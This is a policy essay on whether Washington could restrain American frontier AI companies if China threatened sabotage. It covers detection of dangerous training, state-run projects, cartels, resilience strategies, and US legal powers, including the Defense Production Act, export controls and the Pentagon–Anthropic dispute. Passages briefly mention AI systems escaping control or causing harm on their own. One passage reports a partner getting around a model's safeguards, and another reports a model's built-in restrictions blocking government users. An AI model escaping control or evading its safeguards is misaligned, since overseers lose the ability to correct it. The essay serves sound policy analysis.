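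The more companies develop frontier AI, the harder it is for a government to get all of them to stop. In his AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing it. If twelve laboratories each had an independent 95% chance of obeying a request to stop, the chance that all of them would obey would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. A government with one strong legal power over the whole industry would do better, because the companies would not be deciding separately. If it relied on persuasion, it might do worse than 54%, since each refusal would give the other companies a reason to reconsider.

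A company that stops a project under threat of sabotage will want to know that the rest of its work is safe. But if it rents space in the same data centre as a competitor that refuses to stop, stopping gives it little protection, because an attack on the competitor could damage its work too. Moving out might be safer, but large blocks of computing power are scarce.

Mueller suggests that promises work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Governments can easily arrange this with each other, since a state can offer trade or technology and withdraw it later. But a benefit to the United States as a whole would reward companies that ignored the agreement as well as those that kept it. The American government would have to find a way to pass the reward only to the companies that kept it.

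A company may also prefer to say nothing rather than show that it has stopped a dangerous project, because it would have to reveal that it had one. The rival state might discover that the work was further along than it had thought and demand more, and competitors might learn valuable secrets.

Supporters could reply that the rival can spare the companies that stop and sabotage the one that doesn't. Inspections like those Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help the rival tell them apart. This is probably the best reply, and it would reduce the number of companies Washington needed to control. But it would require the American government to stand by while China attacked an American company on American soil. If Washington defended that company, the companies that had stopped would be drawn into a conflict they had tried to avoid.

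Washington needs a similar assurance that Beijing can restrain China's companies. Inspections can show whether a site is complying today, but not whether the government could stop a new company from starting the same work next year.

### Telling a dangerous data centre from a busy one

A state has to find the right project before it can threaten to sabotage it. Arnold thinks the MAIM proposal underestimates this problem. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In another, it misses an important new design for AI models and does nothing while China takes the lead.

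Commercial use makes false alarms more likely, because a large, busy data centre may only be answering questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, but Arnold doubts that either the United States or China would do so accurately and in time. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, partly because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

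Even good intelligence might not be enough. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 large data centres, two of which are running a recursion. A foreign intelligence service recognises a dangerous site 90% of the time and wrongly suspects a harmless one 10% of the time. On average it will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. A single secret government laboratory might be harder to find than a company's data centre, but once the service found it, there would be less doubt about its purpose.

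Watching buildings also misses progress that doesn't require bigger ones. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for much less than leading American models cost. Its release in January 2025 surprised officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as many American developers. Arnold concludes that intelligence services must also follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data.

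Companies have good commercial reasons to hide these things. A developer would keep a better training method secret from competitors even if no foreign government were interested. A rival state also can't assume that the models on sale are the best ones a company has. Anthropic held back its Mythos model out of caution, but a foreign government might not be able to tell whether a company is being cautious or secretive.

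Even a spy who obtained a company's internal test results might misread them. Abecassis notes that developers struggle to predict how good the next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. They can also improve a finished model considerably with further training or software that lets it work on long tasks, and they don't always foresee the results.

A worried rival also couldn't learn much by asking Washington if officials know as little about the companies as Hendrycks fears. CNAS (2025) warns that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. It expects companies' voluntary information sharing with the government to prove insufficient, because they will have more to lose from openness over time. An official denial would do little to reassure a rival that suspected the official was only repeating what the company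 said.

Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now, because Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and the Chinese state can watch people more freely. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which gives American analysts one advantage. On either side, an agent who can see whether a company has started a recursion can probably also steal the method, and the company will regard the theft as an attack whatever the agent's government intended.

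Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility increases the risk of war, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least offers talks and inspections to reduce the confusion. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney said that visibility was not yet a serious problem, because security was terrible and there were few frontier data centres, but that it would become one later.

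That seems a fair description of the near future for Chinese spying on American companies. It is incomplete as a general answer, because although rivals might well fear each other without MAIM, this doesn't help a threat reach the right company. Rehman and colleagues also thought a standing threat of sabotage would make misperception more dangerous. In a passage Mazarr quotes, they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. If they had to watch many companies, they would have more activity to misread.

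### What Beijing would believe about American companies

Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate AI's military potential, because a frightened rival is more likely to attack. But he notes that the American government has a small voice in this debate compared with companies and individuals who want investors to believe in AGI (AI that can match or surpass humans at a broad range of important tasks). An American diplomat might assure Beijing that progress will be gradual in the same week that a chief executive promises investors a lasting lead.

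The executives' statements that Hendrycks and Khoja quote give China a stronger motive for sabotage, which makes the threat more believable. The statements could also provoke an attack that neither government wants. Officials can tone down their own speeches but have much less control over a company's fundraising.

Chinese leaders might dismiss the executives' claims as salesmanship. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no decisive moment approaching. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to use.

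Another reason China might not attack, he suggests, is that its leaders may doubt that Washington could effectively control and use AGI developed by an American company. A lead that the American government cannot turn into military power is less threatening. This reassures China if what it fears most is American domination, but doubts about Washington's control make matters worse if it is more afraid of an AI that escapes everyone's control. Those doubts also make it less useful to threaten Washington, so China might turn to the company instead.

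Supporters answer Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about foresight by citing the alertness of intelligence agencies. That alertness probably helps governments understand the general danger, but it is less helpful for judging whether one company's announcement is a research plan or an attempt to raise money. A foreign government usually has to make that judgement without seeing the company's accounts or computing schedules.

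Private ownership also makes sabotage harder to present as legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people see training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Even if opinion shifts as supporters of the deterrent expect, it might shift more slowly for a company with millions of customers than for a military laboratory, because many of those customers would be in countries whose support the attacker wanted.

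A state threatening sabotage also has to consider retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use the American warning of a nuclear response to cyberattack to show that vague red lines can work, but that warning also discourages the more destructive kinds of sabotage on which MAIM relies. Wildeford and Delaney, citing the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, suggest that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

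An attack on a private company is not quite an attack on the state, so China might hope for a milder response, but relying on that would be dangerous when the company's computers support much of the economy. Limited cyberattacks are safer, and Delaney notes that they are already a normal part of relations between states. They are more believable as threats, but they are also the easiest attacks for a company to recover from. Abecassis points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to the last good version of a model, losing only the work done since.

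## The case for changing who builds AI or who is bound

A threat to Washington might never influence the company building the AI, so some proposals would change what threats between governments can achieve. The US government could take charge of the most dangerous project, so that the party being threatened is also the builder. Companies could join states as members of an agreement and answer for their own conduct. Or the United States and China could both give up threats of sabotage and make their AI industries hard to sabotage. Some supporters of these ideas mainly want to beat China, while others mainly want to avoid a war.

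### A project under government control

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) again covered AI.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI tried to work out how such a project would run. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data-centre builders. Like Hendrycks, they think China may know more about the leading American laboratories than Washington does. American agencies cannot constitutionally spy on American companies, so an advance might help the Chinese military before the American one.

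The "Manhattan Project" that Harris and Harris propose is a public-private partnership in which companies, rather than government scientists, would build the AI. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some officials, doubted that the government could run frontier AI research day to day. Harris and Harris would probably put the Department of Energy in charge, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear nonproliferation. Officials would supervise the work in general terms but closely monitor security, whether people could control the AI, and who was allowed to give it orders.

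This would make it easier for a foreign threat to influence the people doing the work. Beijing would know whom to warn. The officials in charge could talk directly to researchers and check whether a rival's alarm had any basis, whereas Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some laboratories use their policy staff to filter what the government learns. Harris and Harris also want the project to be able to halt development, for example after a serious security breach or if controlling a superintelligence looked too difficult. A president could use the same authority to stop the work in response to a foreign threat.

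All of this applies only to work inside the project, so Beijing would still have to worry about any leading developer that stayed out. Harris and Harris want to concentrate private investment in one project and raise the possibility of merging laboratories. Whether Washington could force an unwilling company to take part depends on American law.

Private investors would have to stay involved in a national project because of its cost. Harris and Harris expected the biggest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and thought a national project would cost significantly more per year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the spending of the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion for 2026, roughly two-fifths of that budget.

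Harris and Harris propose that investors keep paying to make the AI more capable. In return, investors would share the profits from any model the project could safely sell, and might get tax breaks. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, since investors have little reason to. But an order to halt would cost investors their promised return, and they would probably fight it. The government would gain authority over the work without removing the commercial pressure to continue.

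Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Harris and Harris concede much of this. Everyone they spoke to agreed that the project's energy demand would reveal it. Harris and Harris warn that the data centre would become "a magnet for sabotage" and recommend building it far from towns. They also expect quieter obstruction. China makes many of the parts for American data centres, and it might slow deliveries of generators and transformers in a way that looked like ordinary supply trouble.

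The project would also break MAIM's rule that data centres should stay unfortified. Harris and Harris want a new, heavily protected site because the research teams they know of doubt that anyone can make an existing data centre secure enough. Their plan also includes operations to disrupt Chinese AI from the start. With its own laboratories under attack and a fortified American site under construction, Beijing would have a strong reason to act before the site was finished.

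Harris and Harris answer that sabotage is just as likely if companies are left to do the work alone. They expect that China would wait until an American company came close to superintelligence, steal the model, sabotage the company's training and infrastructure, and then build superintelligence itself. They may be right that a spy agency would care more about how close a project is to superintelligence than about who owns it. But Mueller thought China might be held back by doubt about whether Washington could make use of AGI that a private company had built, and government control would remove that doubt.

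A further problem is that a national project of this kind exists to stay ahead of China. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took the idea of cooperating with China on it seriously. A warning from Beijing would reach the project's leaders quickly, but they would probably respond by improving their defences.

Washington might well prefer to help the companies without taking charge of them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise involving a Chinese "moonshot" programme for AGI and an American company's request for government support. Participants often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that a government that overstepped its relationship with the laboratories would slow innovation and erode foreign trust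 in American technology. Such help would leave the companies in control of their research but make it look like a national effort, so a rival would have more cause for alarm while there would still be no official who could stop the work.

### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, start from the failure of ordinary arms control. States rarely accept limits on a weapon unless they can check that others comply, and they tolerate inspectors only if the inspectors won't learn too much about other things. Both conditions are hardest to meet when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

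Nuclear power has neither to the same degree. An inspector who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft. An inspector checking a general-purpose AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, and could learn military and commercial secrets in the process. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think it would be a mistake to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Their argument also counts against the data-centre inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, unless an AI inspector could report only whether a developer had complied.

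Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep AI's military uses recognisable rather than limit AI itself. Their precedent is rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the launchers stayed above ground. Neither country did this to help inspectors, but afterwards outsiders could tell the two apart. AI tends to make military and civilian equipment harder to distinguish. A crewless cargo ship fitted with missile launchers, for example, may look like any other cargo ship.

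The cartel, made up of the leading AI states and companies, would use rules to separate military AI from civilian AI again. Vaynman and Volpe offer preliminary examples of these rules. Members might require every military AI system to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinctive hardware and make decisions in a form that people can audit. Developers might have to build military AI on computers cut off from civilian networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards before a member would supply them with advanced military AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, already sets this kind of condition for its customers.

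They include companies because private developers may do as much as governments to decide how people use AI. But they don't expect companies to join out of concern for humanity. They find that some companies joined earlier agreements because certified goods sold better. Wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label fetches a higher price, and major retailers insist on it. American chemical companies feared exclusion instead, since staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also provide services that companies cannot, as customs agencies do in the 86 countries of the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

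For AI companies, the main attraction would be government contracts, above all military ones. Vaynman and Volpe also note that some rules could make it harder for newcomers to compete, which gives the industry's leaders another reason to like those rules.

These motives seem strong enough for what the cartel would ask, since adding a watermark to military software is a small concession for a defence contract. But a company that had staked its future on an intelligence recursion would be very unlikely to give it up to keep some government customers. A loss of $600 million a year mattered to the chemical industry, while the largest technology companies are spending more than a thousand times that sum on computing in 2026.

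A company could run a recursion in an ordinary commercial data centre, sell nothing to any army, and break none of the proposed standards. The cartel would bind companies directly, which MAIM does not, but it would leave out the activity that MAIM is most meant to stop.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that members of a cartel will cheat if cheating brings a large advantage or one that they can keep secret for long. Their plan therefore assumes that being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and that the rules would not expose corporate secrets that matter to a country's wider position. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that being first could give a state that much power over its adversaries, and if they are right, no state could safely trust a cartel. A cartel could work if Vaynman and Volpe are right, but states would then also have much less reason to threaten sabotage.

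Enforcement might also be uneven. An article from NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. On this view, American law would hold American companies to the rules while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored them. The article compares this to Germany's implementation of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet arms control. Its claim about Chinese intentions is hard to check, but uneven enforcement is a fair worry for any cartel whose members police their own companies. Audits by other members would help if the auditors could do them without learning the secrets that put AI in the dead zone.

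Some people in the industry want an agreement that goes further. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Such an agreement would address recursion itself, but it would need much more intrusive checks than a watermark on weapons software, and the employees who signed do not run the companies.

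In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) would open the field to more companies. In their scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research would make it much easier for a rival to see what a company was doing. But companies would have to give up their most closely guarded trade secrets, and the threat of destruction would remain.

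### Resilience without threats of sabotage

Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The plan centres on resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and duplicating AI infrastructure, along with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training.

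The plan depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with many discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. In that case, a rival would never have to choose between attacking at once and accepting defeat. Mazarr worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist group making a new pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Threats between superpowers would do little to prevent those.

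Mazarr would also bring back the fear of retaliation that kept the nuclear peace. He wants an AI industry that can survive an attack, backed by a government that can retaliate in many ways.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy, which they call "AGI Rideout". They would make the AI industry more resilient and also develop the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog review, describes some of the institutions involved, including a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch foreign progress.

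Both plans are attractive mainly because they would work without any company obeying a foreign threat. Nobody would have to detect a recursion in a busy data centre or promise to spare the companies that had stopped. Backup copies and second suppliers, which weaken deterrence under MAIM, would make the country safer. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that most protective measures provide little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new weapons would.

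Someone has to pay for protection, mostly in advance. Mueller points out that partial protection may be worth little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. One careful company therefore does little for the country if its competitors and suppliers are careless.

Some fixes are cheap. Harris and Harris mention one serious weakness at data centres that would cost a few hundred thousand dollars to correct. Other fixes would require a different kind of building, or parts that only China now supplies. Strong protection can also restrict how a site operates. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that run already trained AI models, with limited outside connections, fixed software and tight control over who enters. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that constantly changes its software would find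 it hard to work under such rules.

A simple calculation shows why companies would buy too little protection. Let *K* be its cost, *d* the amount by which it lowers the chance of losing a site, *L* the company's loss if the site is destroyed, and *E* the additional loss to everyone else. The company will pay if

*K < dL*

but the country benefits whenever

*K < d(L + E)*

Suppose that protecting a $30 billion site costs $2 billion and makes its loss 5 percentage points less likely. The company would save only $1.5 billion on average, so it declines. If the loss would also cost the rest of the economy $30 billion, the total saving is $3 billion and the protection is worth having. To get it built, the government would have to contribute at least $500 million or make it compulsory. These numbers are invented, but wherever other businesses depend on a company's data centres, protecting them is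 worth more to the economy as a whole than to the company.

Customers might pay part of the cost of security. The way a company makes money from AI can raise or lower its users' demand for safety and security (CNAS, 2026). A company that sells to banks can probably charge more for security than one that offers a free chatbot. In a study of the "AI pentathlon", RAND researchers argue that resilience may even give a company a strategic advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common. That is plausible for outages and ordinary hacking, but customers are less likely to pay for protection against an attack by a superpower, since few have ever seen one.

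Mazarr does not say how companies and taxpayers should divide the cost. According to the *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT*, Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout "relatively low-cost". The anonymous reviewer doubts this because Rideout would involve duplicate infrastructure and new agencies, but gives no cost estimate. The reviewer also expects commercial secrecy, pressure from investors and foreign partnerships to make national coordination harder than the strategy assumes.

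A more serious objection is that neither plan restrains anyone's research. Mazarr's plan includes work on controlling AI but sets no limit on what a company may build. If a company started a recursion it could not control, a rival would find it harder to stop a dispersed and well-defended industry. A fast recursion would also undermine the forecast on which Mazarr's plan relies. The *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* makes the same point about Rideout, warning that a country might ride out the early stages and then never be able to catch up.

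The mutual promise is also fragile. Mazarr accepts that promises alone won't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. A promise between governments also places no duty on companies. If an American developer announced a sudden breakthrough, Chinese leaders might decide that the promise had become too dangerous to keep, even if Washington had kept its side. They might also see newly hardened data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, much as Hendrycks and Khoja would.

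The choice between these proposals depends on facts nobody yet knows. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a newer RAND strategy that lists the main uncertainties (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). If one country can gain a decisive lead and keep it, going it alone may make sense. If countries can restrain AI development together, cooperative strategies become available. RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. Clark thinks current American policy mostly accelerates AI development.

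The table sets out what each proposal would mean for private companies.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who enforces | What companies must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-backed project | Companies inside the project | Probably the Department of Energy, with security agencies | Official supervision, strict security and limits on which models they can sell |
| AI cartel | Member states and companies, and outsiders that want their military AI | The members, through audits and refusal to supply | Watermarks, separate hardware and audits for military AI |
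| Resilient Equilibrium | The American and Chinese governments | Each government watches the other | No limit on research, but hardened and duplicated infrastructure |
| AGI Rideout | Nobody, as far as the pace of AI is concerned | New American agencies would coordinate | Hardening and dispersal, with no settled division of the cost |

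## Whether Washington can restrain American AI companies

The indirect route works only if the host state can restrain its companies, and the United States hosts most of the largest AI projects. Its officials need legal authority over the work a rival fears and the political will to use that authority on an industry the country relies on. They also need a way to show the rival that a company has stopped that work.

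Officials could demand to know what a company is building, insist that it serve the government first, delay the release of a model, or order the company to stop training one. Only the last would halt an intelligence recursion, and it has the least support in American law.

### The Defense Production Act

Hendrycks suggested using the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report what their models can do, but a president can't use it to seize a data centre. The act dates from the Korean War, and Congress let four of its seven titles expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

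The Defense Production Act's remaining powers of compulsion are in Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes a routine power from a much broader one. The routine power lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before any others, which for an AI company would mean giving the military priority access to its existing models. Under the broader power, the president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions national defence seems to need. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but courts have said little about its limits.

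Allocation is the power in the act that comes closest to letting a president halt training. A president might declare that the armed forces need a block of computing power and order its owner to withdraw it from a particular project. The company would reply that Congress meant to help the military get supplies, not to let officials forbid research. It could cite the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find vast powers in vague laws. The Supreme Court recently used that doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The company could also argue that training a model is expression, a question American courts have not settled.

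Even an unlawful order might restrain a company for a while. Refusing to obey is a crime, so the company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order temporarily. Getting that block can take only days.

Title III of the Defense Production Act offers companies money to produce more, so it is of little use for stopping them. Trump used it for natural gas in April 2026, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a Congressional Research Service overview of a bill to revise the act. In October he announced up to $150 million more for oil refining and storage, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

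Title VII allows the government to gather information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Trump cancelled that requirement in 2025. Hendrycks's proposal therefore has a contested precedent. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read Title VII as a way to inspect books and records for weak points in the country's supply chains, and doubt that it allows officials to demand a model for testing.

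Title VII also allows competitors to make some agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. This might protect AI companies that agree to pause together, but it could not force any company to join.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A draft of that autumn's stopgap spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). He invoked the act again on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026), which suggests that the extension became law.

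Congress must act by 11 December or let most of the Defense Production Act lapse, as it did in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new contracts with priority status, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The provision on agreements between competitors is one of the few that never expire. But a promise to Beijing that relied on Title I might lose its legal basis within weeks.

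### Export controls, emergency powers and voluntary tests

Officials can act more quickly through export controls, which cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

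Export controls apply only when technology reaches a foreigner. If a company's American staff train a model in Indiana and keep it there, they export nothing.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions, looks even less suitable. Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss it as a basis for reviewing American models because courts would probably reject such a strained reading of the law.

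Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing. A company would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks with a new model before releasing it widely. If the model looked dangerous, the federal cybersecurity agency would help likely victims prepare. They thought companies might agree because none would want to be blamed for cyberattacks after skipping a federal test.

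Trump took a similar approach. His Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Later that month the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the arrangement is when officials can impose export controls on a company at short notice.

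### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to accept fewer limits on AI, whereas complying with a foreign threat would require Washington to impose more. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

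That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records these facts as undisputed.

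On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

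The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

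Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic might have stopped the company from training models. Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, are both defence contractors, and the ban, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A government can therefore stop a developer's research without a law about AI if it can cut off the developer's access to data centres.

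Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. She said the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had punished the company without first giving it a fair process. She also found that the ban on contractors exceeded the powers Congress had granted. Officials weakened their case by continuing to negotiate a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a security risk. Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration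 illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

But her ruling left a separate designation standing, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*. Hegseth had made that designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had good grounds for concern about the use of Claude in work on its information systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors did the work. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

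The judges disagreed about whether a company that means no harm can be a supply-chain risk. The majority held that it can, because the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at people who sabotage equipment by deception. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, supports her reading. CCIA fears that officials can now use the law to coerce companies over openly stated contract terms.

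On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases.

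For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot order its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so government contracts influence companies that want them. But a company willing to lose those contracts can keep training models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

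The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, within days of the public release of Fable 5, a version of the company's powerful Mythos model with added safeguards. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

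The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely export-control law, which the government had never before enforced against access to an AI model. Of the things the controls might cover, he thinks model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but customers abroad never receive them. Certain answers from a model, such as help with a cyberattack, might also count as controlled information.

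Remote use of the model is much harder to classify as an export. American export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use software running on American servers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law already covered it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, who had been the White House's senior AI official, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the flaw could give users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor weaknesses, which officials already knew about and which other public models shared.

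The partner was reportedly Amazon. If so, the government acted after learning of the danger from one of the company's own investors. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not challenge the order in court. On 26 June the department allowed a limited group of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic then began restoring access worldwide, and Fable 5 went back on public sale. The shutdown had lasted 18 days. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue the government over its loss of access.

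### Power over release is not power over training

The June order showed that officials could remove a leading model from the world market in a few hours. But it did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using both models or training better ones.

A rival worried about a recursion would care far more about training than about release. A recursion happens inside a laboratory, so a company could obey every restriction on release while its AI systems designed their successors. If research ran at the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a company could do about ten months of ordinary research during a 30-day government review.

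The ban on foreign employees came closest to affecting research. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Most leading laboratories would slow down without their foreign staff, but a recursion would slow less than other research because AI systems would be doing the work.

The table gives a rough estimate of the most that each instrument could do.

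| Instrument | Disclosure | Priority access | Delayed release | Halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | Yes | Doubtful | Only through an untested use of allocation |
| Title III | No | Can pay for extra supply | No | No |
| Title VII | Reports, but probably not models | No | No | No |
| Export controls | Some, through licence applications | No | Yes, if foreigners would gain access | No, but they can exclude foreign staff |
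| Emergency economic powers | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Purchasing and supply-chain rules | As a condition of a contract | As a condition of a contract | Only by bargaining | Only through a wide ban on contractors, which a court struck down |
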